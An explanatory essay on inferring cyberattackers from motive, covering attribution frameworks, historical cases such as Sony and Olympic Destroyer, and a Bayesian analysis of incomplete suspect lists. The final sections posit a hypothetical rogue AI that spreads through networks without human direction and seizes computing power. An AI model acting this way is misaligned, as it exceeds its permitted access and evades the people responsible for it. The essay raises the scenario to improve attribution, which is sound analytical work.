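# Motive-based attribution of cyberattacks when the attacker is an AI

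## How do investigators infer an attacker from who benefits?

Attributing a cyberattack means working out who carried it out and on whose behalf. The attack may involve stealing documents, demanding a ransom or sabotage, and the investigators may work for the victim, a security company, the police or an intelligence agency. They usually begin with technical traces, such as the malicious software (malware) the attacker left behind, the internet addresses it contacted and the hours when someone was logged in. Many also ask who would have wanted the attack, since log files don't show this. Lawyers call this question *cui bono*, Latin for "who benefits?". Motive-based attribution means inferring the culprit from the answer and from the political situation at the time of the attack.

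Rupp and Paulus (2023) observe in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* that a state's choice of political response depends primarily on whether it knows who is behind an operation. In 2018 the White House and the US Department of Defense both published strategies that promised to name attackers publicly more often, partly to deter and embarrass them (C4ISRNET, *Why the government will publicly name the hackers who attack the US*, 2018). If a government names the wrong attacker, its protest, sanctions or counterattack will target the wrong party.

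### From the machine to the sponsor

"Who did it?" can have several correct answers at once. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* gives an invented example. George, working from Greece, breaks into a Department of Defense computer in San Francisco through a hijacked computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior officer in Russia's security service. Two weeks earlier, over dinner, Ivan had told Sergey that something at a Defense Department site in San Francisco was giving him trouble, but they did not discuss hacking.

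An investigator may be trying to identify the machine used in an attack, the person at the keyboard, or the party ultimately responsible. The operator carries out the steps of an attack, and the sponsor is the government, group or person that ordered or paid for it. Traces on the computers lead from San Francisco to Arkansas and, with luck and the right legal papers, to Greece. They do not show who was at the keyboard, since someone may have stolen George's password. Investigators need other clues for that, such as a question about the site's security that George posted in a private forum eight days before the break-in. Lin holds that technical forensics alone cannot identify the sponsor. One could make a plausible case against Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and the choice among them is partly political. Only a friendship and a motive connect Ivan to the break-in.

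In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) divide attribution into three levels. Analysts ask how the attack worked at the tactical level, what its overall design and the attacker's profile were at the operational level, and who was responsible and why at the strategic level. Uncertainty tends to increase from the tactical level to the strategic. Analysts can learn how an intruder got in from forensic evidence, but to identify a motive they have to form hypotheses and test them. Some crime is an exception, because financial motives are easier to recognise than political ones.

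Rid and Buchanan point out that investigators can start from either motive or technical evidence. Political tension or intuition sometimes alerts officials to an operation before any technical alarm does, and their suspicion then guides what the technicians look for.

### Four phases and six kinds of evidence

*Attribution of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Timo Steffens, 2020) draws on almost a decade of tracking advanced persistent threats (APTs), sophisticated hacker groups that usually work for a state and keep up their campaigns for years. In an interview with Lindsey O'Donnell-Welch, Steffens divides attribution into four phases: investigators collect data, group attacks that seem to have the same author, decide who is responsible, and communicate the result. They should draw on six sources of evidence, which Steffens abbreviates as MICTIC: malware, infrastructure, control servers, telemetry,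 intelligence and cui bono (who benefits).

In an invented example, the country of Norland is planning a naval quay in waters that its neighbour Estmark also claims. Norland's port authority finds that someone has copied the plans, and its investigators collect the following evidence.

| Source | What it covers | What Norland's investigators have |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | The attacker's software | A remote-control program that anyone can download; its settings are in Estmark's language |
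| Infrastructure | Domain names and other internet resources | A web address that imitates a ferry company, with a false name in the registration |
| Control servers | Machines from which the attacker steers the malware | One rented server, whose logs the police have copied |
| Telemetry | Reports from security products on customers' machines | The same program at a dredging firm and at the fisheries ministry |
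| Intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants | Nothing yet |
| Cui bono | Who gains, and the political context | Estmark's claim to the waters |

Quantity matters at this stage. Two timestamps make no pattern, Steffens remarks, but a great many may reveal a time zone. Norland has three hundred logins, nearly all of them within the office hours of a zone that Estmark shares with four other countries. (Investigators call such working hours, holidays and habits a pattern of life.)

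Investigators infer an intruder's motive from what the intruder went looking for. Rid and Buchanan give the usual rules of thumb, each of which links a type of stolen information to a type of human organisation. Credit card numbers suggest organised criminals; product designs suggest competing companies in countries that practise economic espionage; papers on military or political strategy suggest an intelligence agency. Sometimes the code itself shows what the intruder wanted. The malware in an operation called Ouroboros, for example, contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue".

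To **cluster** is to group attacks that probably have the same author, and Steffens considers this the hardest phase of attribution. Security companies usually agree about the country behind a campaign but disagree "fervently" about which attacks belong to which group, because groups exchange people and tools, and many use publicly available software. In the Norland case, the remote-control program also turned up at the dredging firm and the ministry, but many intruders use it. The analysts believe the three break-ins are one campaign because all three victims had worked on the quay. Steffens's definition allows this, since it covers attacks that are "technically and strategically similar". The analysts have therefore relied on motive before anybody has named a suspect, and they may not notice, because on paper they have only sorted incidents. Some companies deliberately separate sorting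 from naming. Under TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework*, analysts track clusters early and assign a final name only when the data can support it.

To **charge** is to attribute the cluster to a country, an organisation or a person. Norland's team lists four candidates: Estmark's naval intelligence, a foreign builder that hopes to win the contract, a criminal gang and a disgruntled employee. The team rules out the gang because nobody has demanded a ransom or offered the plans for sale. It rules out the builder because the intruder copied depth charts but left the price sheets, which a rival builder would have wanted most. It rules out the employee because someone who worked at the port would have had no reason to break into the fisheries ministry. That leaves Estmark, which also fits the language settings and office hours, so the team reports that Estmark is probably responsible. The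 team eliminated the other candidates by motive and used the technical evidence to support the result.

Investigators use motive mainly to narrow the list of suspects. In 2012 a spying campaign called Gauss hit Lebanese financial institutions, and observers suspected that it was meant to uncover money laundering by Hizballah, the Lebanese armed movement. Few governments would go to such trouble to do that. Rid and Buchanan think political context can significantly reduce the number of suspects in highly targeted attacks that nobody claims, but they add that technical analysts are ill-equipped to judge that context.

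Analysts also use motive to tie a known group to a state, by comparing what the group steals with what the state wants. The security company Mandiant did this in 2013 for a group it called APT1. According to Lin, the industries APT1 had stolen from matched those that China had identified as strategic to its growth. Mandiant then looked for an organisation that fit, and found a unit of the People's Liberation Army with a similar mission and resources, in the area where much of the activity seemed to originate. Motive helped Mandiant decide where to look, but its attribution rested mostly on evidence about the unit's recruitment, location and fibre-optic lines.

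Motive helped investigators characterise the group APT41, which had stolen source code and customer data as spies do, and had also stolen for revenue. According to *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, a guide for practitioners, this mixture became part of the argument that APT41 had both state and criminal objectives. The guide cautions that motive is hard to infer from targets alone, and that the inference is stronger when the infrastructure and the attacker's working methods support it.

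Norland's government must now decide what to **communicate**, and to whom. Rid and Buchanan recommend using the language of probability and being more open about evidence than officials usually prefer. Governments sometimes only hint at who was responsible. In October 2012 the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, described Shamoon, a virus that had disabled 30,000 workstations at the Saudi state oil company, and a few paragraphs later said that Iran was trying to use cyberspace to its advantage. He offered no evidence of a link, but the international press widely reported the speech as an accusation against Iran.

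Whatever Norland publishes, the label "Estmark group" will outlast the case. Steffens told O'Donnell-Welch that analysts now seldom attribute an attack from scratch. They link it to a known group, cite the earlier finding and skip the later phases. The next attribution to the "Estmark group" will therefore rely on a judgement about motive that somebody made in a case about a quay. This shortcut fails when the attacker is new or has changed every tool and habit, because analysts have no earlier case to cite. *Know your enemy, know yourself* (2019), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, raises this difficulty but offers little reassurance. With a new attacker, analysts have to rely more on context.

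### How much weight motive gets

In 2018 the US intelligence community issued *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*. Its coordinating body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), describes the guide as a compendium of best practices with a simple scheme for describing attribution when the information is incomplete or contradictory. ODNI wanted its *Cyber Threat Framework*, a common vocabulary for cyber incidents, to focus on "objective" data from sensors. Sensors can record a login or a deleted file but not the reason for it, so by this standard motive is not objective data, and analysts have to add it as their own judgement.

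Writers outside government rank evidence of who benefits in much the same way. Lin considers it helpful to ask who would benefit most, but says that neither this question nor any other single source is enough to identify the responsible party. The security company DomainTools, in a white paper on attribution, accepts that code can reveal some intention. Shamoon, for example, contained routines for deleting data, and NotPetya, which looked like ransomware, had no working way to decrypt the victim's files. But DomainTools says that going further and inferring purpose and desire is difficult to defend without substantial non-technical evidence. It is also wary of verdicts such as "this is linked to China" because they treat a country as a single actor with a single set of goals.

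This makes motive a less reliable kind of evidence, but it can have more influence than its reliability warrants because better evidence about sponsors is so scarce. Intercepted messages, subpoenas and informants are mostly available to governments, so a private analyst trying to identify the sponsor may have little to go on except the choice of victims and the news. This was true in Norland's case. Steffens counts language strings and registration details among the things that are easy to fake, and office hours in one time zone fit five countries. Without the dispute over the waters, there is hardly a case against Estmark. Anyone staging a false flag, which means planting evidence to make an attack look like someone else's work, would also have chosen that quay.

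Investigators also infer motive from the sponsor. In The Record's *Cyber Attribution Is More Art Than Science*, Steffens describes calming managers who feared their factory networks were in danger. If the traces resemble those of a group whose country spies but has never shown an interest in sabotage, the machinery is probably safe. But if an earlier analyst had inferred the sponsor from the motive and got it wrong, that mistake leads to false reassurance. The record is mixed on how often human attackers have misled investigators in this way.

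### When the operator is not a person

An attack usually requires, among other things, "some tasking from a customer or sponsor", as Steffens put it to O'Donnell-Welch, and investigators who ask *cui bono* are asking about that customer. Lin mentioned that the perpetrator could be a computer program, though one that someone had set to run by itself. The abstract of the Hoover Institution essay refers to "a specific human being pressing the keys", while a later version of *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes the perpetrator as only "often a human being".

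Investigators can often infer an attacker from who benefits, but the exceptions matter more when AI systems can carry out an intrusion. In a human-directed AI attack, people choose the target and the purpose, and an AI system does much of the work. Activity in the logs may not follow office hours, but the attack still has a sponsor with reasons, so it still makes sense to ask who benefits. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts without human direction or against the wishes of those responsible for it. Nobody ordered its attack, and anyone who gains from it may have had no part in it.

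Investigators work from a suspect list, the set of possible culprits they consider, whether written down or only assumed. Norland's list had four entries, all of them people or human organisations. Suppose a rogue AI seeking computing power had spread from the port to two organisations with connected networks and copied whatever it could reach. The team would have ruled out the gang, the builder and the employee for the same reasons as before, and would have blamed Estmark.

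Can investigators still identify the culprit by asking who benefits when the culprit is an AI acting on its own, with no nationality, no politics and perhaps goals nobody would expect? If not, will defenders keep searching for a human enemy who had nothing to do with the attack?

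## How well has motive identified human attackers?

Investigators have sometimes used motive to find the right human attacker, and have sometimes suspected the wrong one. Five well-known cases between 1998 and 2018 have enough court records, official statements and technical analyses to compare the first suspicion with the outcome. These cases are the baseline for judging how well motive would identify an AI attacker.

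### Teenagers in the middle of a crisis

On 1 February 1998, as the United States prepared for a possible war with Iraq, someone began breaking into unclassified computers at US military bases. Iraq had expelled American weapons inspectors the previous October and declared three sites off-limits in January, and about 2,000 Marines were on their way to the Gulf. The National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reconstructed the break-ins, known as Solar Sunrise, from government files. The intruders used a flaw in the Solaris 2.4 operating system to take full control of servers, and by 25 February the FBI knew of at least 11 compromised systems.

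Almost everything in the context was consistent with an Iraqi attack. The compromised computers handled logistics, administration and accounting, which the military needs to send forces abroad. One connection ran through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The FBI stressed the scale and timing of the intrusions in a memo to all its field offices.

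The culprits were two sixteen-year-olds from Cloverdale, California, and the Israeli teenager who coached them, Ehud Tenenbaum, known online as "The Analyzer". Investigators found them by following connections. *How teens tapped into Pentagon* (Norberg) describes federal experts working from two small internet companies in Santa Rosa that the boys had allegedly used to get online. Both Californians pleaded guilty, according to the IT Law Wiki. The Register's *Solar Sunrise hacker 'Analyzer' escapes jail* reports that an Israeli court gave Tenenbaum six months of community service, a suspended prison sentence and a fine in 2001. One boy's explanation was "It's the power, dude," as relayed by the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998).

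Motive misled officials less than this story suggests. They worried about Iraq, put the Pentagon on 24-hour shifts and set up a crisis team, but they did not publicly accuse anyone. Hamre said that after about a week they thought the intruders were probably ordinary hackers, but the overseas connection kept them from being sure. He also said that people tried to get into defense computers every day, often for fun. Some break-ins will therefore coincide with any crisis, so the timing alone is poor evidence of a link. The Pentagon had been alarmed because the break-ins had become more frequent and more systematic.

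At least one person drew a better inference. According to BRG's *Nervous System*, a consultancy's column, a hacker on the National Security Agency's own attack team had once planned a similar operation for a military exercise. He found the real intrusions meandering and almost pointless, and a poor effort if Iraq was behind them. He too was reasoning about motive, but he compared what the intruders did once inside with what a hostile state would have done, while the others had mostly compared the timing of the intrusions with the news.

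A 2016 attack on Dyn, a New Hampshire company that helps browsers turn website names into internet addresses, caused a briefer scare. On 21 October, eighteen days before the US presidential election, attackers used many machines to flood Dyn with traffic, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Twitter, Amazon, PayPal and Netflix became unreachable or unreliable for several hours. Hackers had already stolen emails from the Democratic National Committee that year, and some people feared that a foreign government was now rehearsing for election day. The fear never led to an official accusation, so Dyn is a weaker test of motive-based attribution than Solar Sunrise.

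The 2016 attack on Dyn was meant to take Sony's PlayStation Network offline and had nothing to do with the election. The Justice Department's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016* reports that one of the attackers, a juvenile at the time, pleaded guilty in 2020. The group had been attacking gamers and gaming platforms since about 2015. Twitter, PayPal and Netflix were affected only because they were also Dyn customers, so an analyst who asked who would gain from taking them offline would have focused on the wrong victims.

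The malware would not have helped that analyst much. The attackers used a variant of Mirai, which takes over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers and joins them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one person's control. Mirai's three creators, aged 20 and 21, pleaded guilty in December 2017. But according to the Justice Department, their involvement with the original version ended in the autumn of 2016, when one of them, Paras Jha, posted the code on a criminal forum for others to use. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported that Jha and another creator, Josiah White, had founded a company that sold protection against large DDoS attacks. So the creators had a commercial interest in such attacks, the people who attacked Dyn had a grudge or a motive related to gaming, and neither group was motivated by the presidential election.

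### Estonia: the right grievance, no proven sponsor

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, out of the centre of Tallinn. Russian officials were furious, and riots broke out in the city. For three weeks from 27 April, floods of traffic hit the websites of the president, parliament, newspapers and banks. On 1 May the foreign minister, Urmas Paet, said that investigators had used internet addresses to identify specific computers and people in Russian government agencies, including the president's administration. Russia denied involvement.

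The case study *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre StratCom COE, contains evidence for both positions. The attacks peaked on 9 May, when Russia celebrates victory over Nazi Germany, and stopped abruptly ten days later. Russia cut rail links at the same time and was the only one of 175 jurisdictions that refused to help. But the attackers had most likely hijacked the Russian government computers that Paet mentioned, as they had hijacked machines in Egypt and South America. Relying heavily on timing and politics, the centre still judged that Russia had probably acted through criminal gangs and patriotic groups that it could disown.

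An Estonian court convicted one person, Dmitri Galushkevich, a 20-year-old student. In January 2008 it fined him 17,500 kroons (about $1,600) for flooding the website of Prime Minister Andrus Ansip's Reform Party. He called this a protest against Ansip (The Baltic Times, *Eesti in brief*, 2008). A spokesman for the prosecutors said he had been the only suspect, though investigations of other offences were continuing (The Moscow Times, *Estonia Fines Man Convicted of Cyber Attack*). To Schneier (2008), in *The Estonia Cyberwar*, the affair looked mundane because the culprit was a local man angry about a statue.

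Galushkevich's conviction cannot account for all the cyberattacks on Estonia. He attacked one party's website between 25 April and 4 May, and the more sophisticated wave, which also hit the banks, began on 4 May. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) therefore goes too far in saying that an Estonian citizen was held responsible for "the attack". Nor has anyone proved that the Russian state was responsible. In 2009 Radio Free Europe reported that a Russian official had admitted his country's responsibility, but Sachs (2009), in *Behind the Estonia Cyber Attacks*, had no other data to support the report.

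Whoever attacked Estonia's networks in spring 2007 was very probably angry that the government had moved a Soviet war memorial, or working for someone who was. But the Kremlin, Russian patriots on web forums and a student in Estonia all shared that grievance, so motive could not show whether the attackers had a sponsor.

Paet accused Russian officials four days into the attack. Edwards and colleagues have a model of why a victim might accuse someone while it is still unsure. In their game, the victim does not know whether the attacker is "vulnerable", meaning that an accusation would hurt it. The victim does best to accuse if its estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

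v* = (C − n) / (g + C)

Here C is the government's loss from an accusation that does the attacker no harm, n is its loss from staying silent, and g is its gain from an accusation that hurts the attacker. If C is 8, g is 4 and n is 2, the threshold for accusing is (8 − 2)/(8 + 4), or 50%. If public anger raises n to 5, the threshold falls to (8 − 5)/(8 + 4), or 25%. Political pressure therefore lowers the confidence a government needs, and it does so in a crisis, when there is also an obvious suspect in the news.

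### Sony: two suspects from the same method

In November 2014 a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures Entertainment and published stolen emails and documents. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government, giving technical grounds in the Justice Department's *Update in Sony Investigation*. The malware shared lines of code, encryption algorithms and deletion methods with earlier North Korean malware; it contained internet addresses that had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure; and the tools resembled those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media companies.

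Sceptics replied with an argument from motive. Rogers (2014), in *Why the Sony hack is unlikely to be the work of North Korea*, argued that the attackers could have made a fortune from Sony's passwords and business documents through theft, sale or extortion. Because they published everything instead, he concluded that they wanted revenge. He also thought that a state that relies on propaganda was unlikely to give up such access to Hollywood, and that the attackers had started mentioning the film only after journalists did, partly to mislead everyone. He thought the most likely culprit was a disgruntled employee, possibly a former one. The security company Norse took its own insider theory to the FBI (Lemos, 2014, *Security Community Debates Source of Sony Pictures Hack*).

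In *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, Schneier doubted both the FBI and the insider theory, since an insider would not have needed all those hacking tools. He listed five possibilities, including North Koreans acting independently and a government that had taken over somebody else's break-in, and said he would not be surprised if the truth was something else. He also warned that analysts pick evidence that fits a story they already have in mind. At least one side had done this. Rogers had quite competently asked who would want the attack, and he reached a different suspect from everyone who thought first of the film.

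Further technical evidence went against Rogers. According to Just Security's *Text of FBI Director's Remarks*, James Comey told a conference in January 2015 that the attackers usually hid behind proxy servers but several times connected directly from addresses that only North Koreans used. A team from across the intelligence agencies had tested rival hypotheses and also concluded that North Korea was responsible. In 2018 prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a programmer at a North Korean front company. The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) draws on about 100 search warrants for about 1,000 email and social media accounts. Some accounts in Park's name had links to accounts the attackers used against Sony.

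Shields also has an answer to Rogers about the film. The attackers had got into Sony's network by sending malware to its employees and to people connected with *The Interview*, so they had not picked up the subject from the newspapers. Their other victims, according to the Justice Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, included a cinema chain and a British company that was producing a drama about a nuclear scientist held prisoner in North Korea. A Sony employee with a grudge had no reason to attack the British company. Motive is most useful in this case when the victims are considered together, because the attack on Sony alone fitted several explanations and the full set of victims fitted only one of them well.

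The same group could still have fooled an analyst who relied on profiles. Prosecutors allege that it stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016. The usual rule of thumb attributes theft on that scale to organised criminals, and few people in 2014 would have expected a government to rob banks.

### Olympic Destroyer: a forged fingerprint

On 9 February 2018, the day of the opening ceremony, malware struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Olympic website went down, so people could not print their tickets, and reporters lost their wireless connection. Within days, researchers had found features in the malware that they associated with groups from China, Russia and North Korea, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*.

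Talos, Cisco's security research arm, compared the malware with software linked to several suspects. The malware checked for a file whose name resembled one from the Bangladesh theft, and it wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as the North Korean group's software did. It generated encryption keys with a function that the security company Intezer had seen only in the malware of APT10, a group that analysts link to China. It spread through networks much like NotPetya, the destructive 2017 program that Western governments blame on Russia. But others could have copied most of these features from published analyses or open-source tools, and Talos declined to name a culprit. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) had already suggested a false flag five days after the attack.

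The most convincing clue was a forged "Rich header", a hidden list that Microsoft's programming tools write into a program to record the tools and versions that built it. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component was identical to one from Bluenoroff, a branch of the Lazarus group, which prosecutors hold responsible for the Sony attack. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed the match on 13 February, thought it too good to be true, and compared the header with the rest of the program, as they describe on the company's blog, Securelist. The header listed Visual Studio 6, but the program referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist when that version came out, and its start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010, so somebody had copied the header from another program. The researchers also found a second copy of the wiper, apparently compiled less than two hours after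 the attack. It had a genuine header, presumably because the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, the researchers re-examined the header partly because the motives did not fit Lazarus and partly because the attackers had not worked as Lazarus usually did. North Korea had sent a team to these Games, and its athletes marched with the South's at the ceremony. Russia's athletes, by contrast, could not compete under their own flag because of a state-sponsored doping scheme. Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* reported that some people suspected Russia for that reason at the time.

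In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) connects the attack on the Olympics with the ban on the Russian flag, and alleges that two of the officers developed parts of the malware. It also attributes other operations to the same unit, against Ukraine's power grid, Emmanuel Macron's party in France and the investigators of a nerve-agent poisoning in Britain. Here too, the whole list of victims is better evidence of the sponsor's interests than the Olympics alone.

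Anyone planting a false flag will frame a party with an obvious motive, as a forger in Norland would have framed Estmark. North Korea and South Korea had never signed a peace treaty, so an analyst who knew the politics only roughly would have found North Korea a plausible culprit, and the forged header would have seemed to confirm it. The Kaspersky researchers did better because they knew what North Korea wanted that month.

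Forgers find it hard to be thorough. Steffens told O'Donnell-Welch that many groups have faked one or more types of evidence, such as by planting foreign words in their malware, but that there is no documented case of a group doing so consistently across all the MICTIC types. The direct connections in the Sony case and the genuine header in the second wiper were lapses in consistency. A pattern of life is harder to fake than a language setting, because an intruder cannot control every clock and log file in the victim's network, and because most professional hackers have a day job and want to spend the evening with family or friends. If a group had ever faked everything, though, analysts would have attributed the attack to another group, and the forgery would not be documented.

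### What the attackers wanted

The successes differ from the failures mainly in whether the attacker had the motive that observers expected. If the charges are right, North Korea and Russia each wanted to punish a public humiliation, an ordinary motive for an authoritarian government and one that anybody who followed the news could guess. The boys in Cloverdale wanted a feeling of power, and the Dyn attackers wanted to take down a games network. Those are ordinary motives for teenagers, but observers worried about Iraq in the first case and the election in the second were expecting someone who would attack an army before a war or the internet before a vote. Estonia falls between the successes and the failures because the attackers probably had the motive everyone supposed, but too many other people shared it for the motive to identify them.

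Motive did not settle any of these cases. Investigators found the Solar Sunrise teenagers by tracing connections, and the strongest evidence in the Sony case came from accounts and internet addresses. The failures are better proven than the successes, because the teenagers pleaded guilty, while no court has tested the accusations against the North Korean and Russian defendants. Five famous cases are also not a fair sample. Any case in which investigators blamed the wrong government and were never corrected would now count as a success.

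Even when investigators suspected the wrong party, the real attackers were of a familiar type. The Pentagon had dealt with bored young hackers for years and considered them from the beginning, so Hamre's officials needed only about a week to judge them the more likely culprits.

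## Why does the reasoning fail when the culprit is not on the suspect list?

In the Solar Sunrise case, Hamre's officials only had to move one familiar suspect above another. But if the real culprit is not on the list, evidence that should clear the listed suspects can make one of them look guiltier.

Reasoning from motive can fail in three ways. The culprit may be missing from the suspect list. The culprit may be on the list but have goals that nobody knows, so motive cannot count for or against it. And because almost every disaster benefits someone, an analyst who asks who benefits will find a suspect whether or not that suspect was involved.

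### Three suspects and two pieces of evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence. An analyst starts with a *prior* for each suspect, which is the probability of guilt before the new evidence. The analyst then estimates a *likelihood*, which is how probable the evidence would be if that suspect were guilty. The analyst multiplies the two for each suspect, then divides each result by the total across suspects to get the *posterior*, the revised probability of guilt.

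Suppose an intruder takes over the rented servers that run a small country's railway scheduling programs, stopping the trains for three days. The country is in a border dispute with its neighbour, state A, and needs the trains to move troops. The analysts start with priors of 0.5 for state A, 0.3 for criminals and 0.2 for terrorists.

They first consider the fact that the attack helps state A. If A were responsible, they would expect this with a probability of 0.6. Criminals look for victims who can pay, so an attack of theirs would help A only by chance, and the analysts put that chance at 0.1. They give terrorists 0.2. (The three likelihoods need not add up to one, because each is about a different supposition.)

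They then learn that, two weeks later, nobody has demanded money or claimed the attack. The intruder is still taking over servers and running calculations on them, though not to mine cryptocurrency, the usual reason thieves steal computing power. All the suspects fit this evidence badly. A state would keep quiet, but it would have little reason to keep stealing computing power after the trains had stopped. Criminals would have asked for money, and terrorists would have claimed the attack. The analysts assign the evidence a likelihood of 0.02 under A and 0.01 under each of the others.

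The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a million imaginary attacks, divided among the suspects according to the priors.

| | State A | Criminals | Terrorists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Those that help A | 300,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 370,000 |
| Those that also have no demand, no claim and continued theft | 6,000 | 300 | 400 | 6,700 |

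After the first piece of evidence, A is responsible for 300,000 of the 370,000 remaining attacks, or 81%. After the second it is responsible for 6,000 of 6,700, or 90%. As a formula, with C for criminals, T for terrorists, E for the evidence and a vertical bar for "given", the rule is

P(A | E) = P(A) × P(E | A) / [P(A) × P(E | A) + P(C) × P(E | C) + P(T) × P(E | T)]

The analysts have become more confident in A because of evidence that A's guilt would have produced only one time in fifty. The formula's denominator adds up only the suspects on the list, so A gained by explaining the evidence twice as well as each of the other two, even though all three explained it poorly. The same flaw affects the plausible-sounding argument that criminals ask for money and terrorists take credit, so if nobody has done either, the attacker must be a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's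 *Inductive Logic*, Bayesian reasoning supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. A hypothesis with weak competitors can therefore gain support even when it explains the evidence poorly.

Only 6,700 of 370,000 attacks, fewer than 2 in 100, remained after the second piece of evidence. Such a small share is a warning that the culprit may not be on the suspect list, and an analyst who reports only the final 90% omits it.

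People who judge without a formula may also grow more confident for poor reasons. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) describes an experiment in which eight experienced racing handicappers predicted the results of 40 past races four times, using 5, then 10, 20 and 40 items of information about each horse. On average, their accuracy stayed the same while their confidence rose steadily.

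### Adding a fourth suspect

Suppose the analysts had put a rogue AI on the list from the start, with a prior of 0.05. They would have multiplied the other priors by 0.95 so that the total stayed at 1, which leaves the ratios between those priors unchanged.

Under this hypothesis, the AI took the servers for their computing power, and the trains stopped because they happened to depend on the same machines. The analysts suppose that such an accident would help A about one time in five, so they set the first likelihood at 0.2. They set the second at 0.5 because an intruder that wanted computing power would probably keep taking it and would not need to demand money or claim credit. They can guess this much without knowing the AI's final aim because computing power is an instrumental goal, which means it helps with almost any aim.

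| | State A | Criminals | Terrorists | Rogue AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 475,000 | 285,000 | 190,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Those that help A | 285,000 | 28,500 | 38,000 | 10,000 | 361,500 |
| Those that also have no demand, no claim and continued theft | 5,700 | 285 | 380 | 5,000 | 11,365 |

State A ends at 50% and the rogue AI at 44%. The only change is that the analysts have compared the same evidence with one more explanation.

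The second piece of evidence, the silence and the continued theft, was mild evidence for A when the list had three suspects. Adding the AI makes it strong evidence against A, because it is 25 times as probable if the AI did it. Heuer calls evidence diagnostic when it affects the relative likelihood of the hypotheses. From a high temperature, for example, a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but can hardly tell which illness it is. Heuer points out that nobody can judge how diagnostic evidence is without a complete set of alternatives.

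Much depends on the AI's prior, and 0.05 was an arbitrary choice. The following table keeps everything else the same.

| Prior for a rogue AI | State A at the end | Rogue AI at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 88% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 78% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 44% |
| 0.10 | 34% | 62% |
| 0.20 | 19% | 79% |

The AI becomes a more likely culprit than A when its prior exceeds about 0.057. Two careful analysts who gave it priors of 0.01 and 0.10 would name different culprits even if they agreed on every fact and likelihood. Analysts can base their priors for states and criminals on a long record of past attacks, but they have no such record for rogue AIs. Bayes' rule therefore shows that A's 90% depended on giving the AI a prior of zero, which nobody had chosen deliberately, but it does not show that the AI did it.

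No evidence can raise a prior probability of zero. Statisticians therefore advise giving a probability of zero or one only to logical falsehoods and logical truths, a maxim Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule. An analyst who gives the AI a prior of 0.001 can still change their mind. If earlier evidence had raised the AI's probability to 1.5%, new evidence 1,000 times as probable if the AI did it as if any other suspect did would raise it to about 94%.

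Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, use a more everyday example. A food inspector tests five dishes at a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. If she considers only these two hypotheses, a careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as a careful one, so she could conclude that the kitchen was careless. But even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes only about three times in 10,000. This makes her wonder whether her test strips were contaminated, which would have made every test positive. If she gives all the hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

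She did not need to test a sixth dish. The evidence overwhelmingly favored her explanation over one rival, but that had told her very little because she had not thought of the best explanation.

### Suspects nobody has thought of

The inspector thought of the test strips in time, but no procedure guarantees that an investigator will. The statistician G. A. Barnard raised this difficulty in a discussion published in 1962 and reposted in 2015 as *The "catch-all" factor*. He said that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and that we can never list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data.

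One remedy is to add an entry for "somebody else". Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis, meaning only that none of the other listed hypotheses is true. It makes the list complete, but it is hard to use in a calculation. The analysts in the railway case could give "somebody else" a prior of 0.05. They would then have to estimate how probable the evidence would be if the culprit were somebody they had not thought of, and they have no basis for that estimate. An estimate of 0 would leave A's probability at 90%, and an estimate of 1 would lower it to 10%.

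The philosopher Abner Shimony, who discussed the catch-all in 1970, suggested giving it no numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop this idea by representing the catch-all's prior and likelihood with symbols that have no values, so only the named hypotheses can be compared with one another. When someone formulates a new hypothesis, they take it out of the catch-all, give it a prior retroactively, work out how well it explains the old evidence, and rescale the rest. The rogue AI was added to the railway example in the same way.

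The analysts can then no longer give an absolute probability for any suspect. They could say that A is 20 times as probable as criminals and 15 times as probable as terrorists, which would hold whatever other culprits are possible, but not that A is 90% likely to be guilty. A minister deciding on sanctions would find this frustrating, but it accurately reflects what the analysts know.

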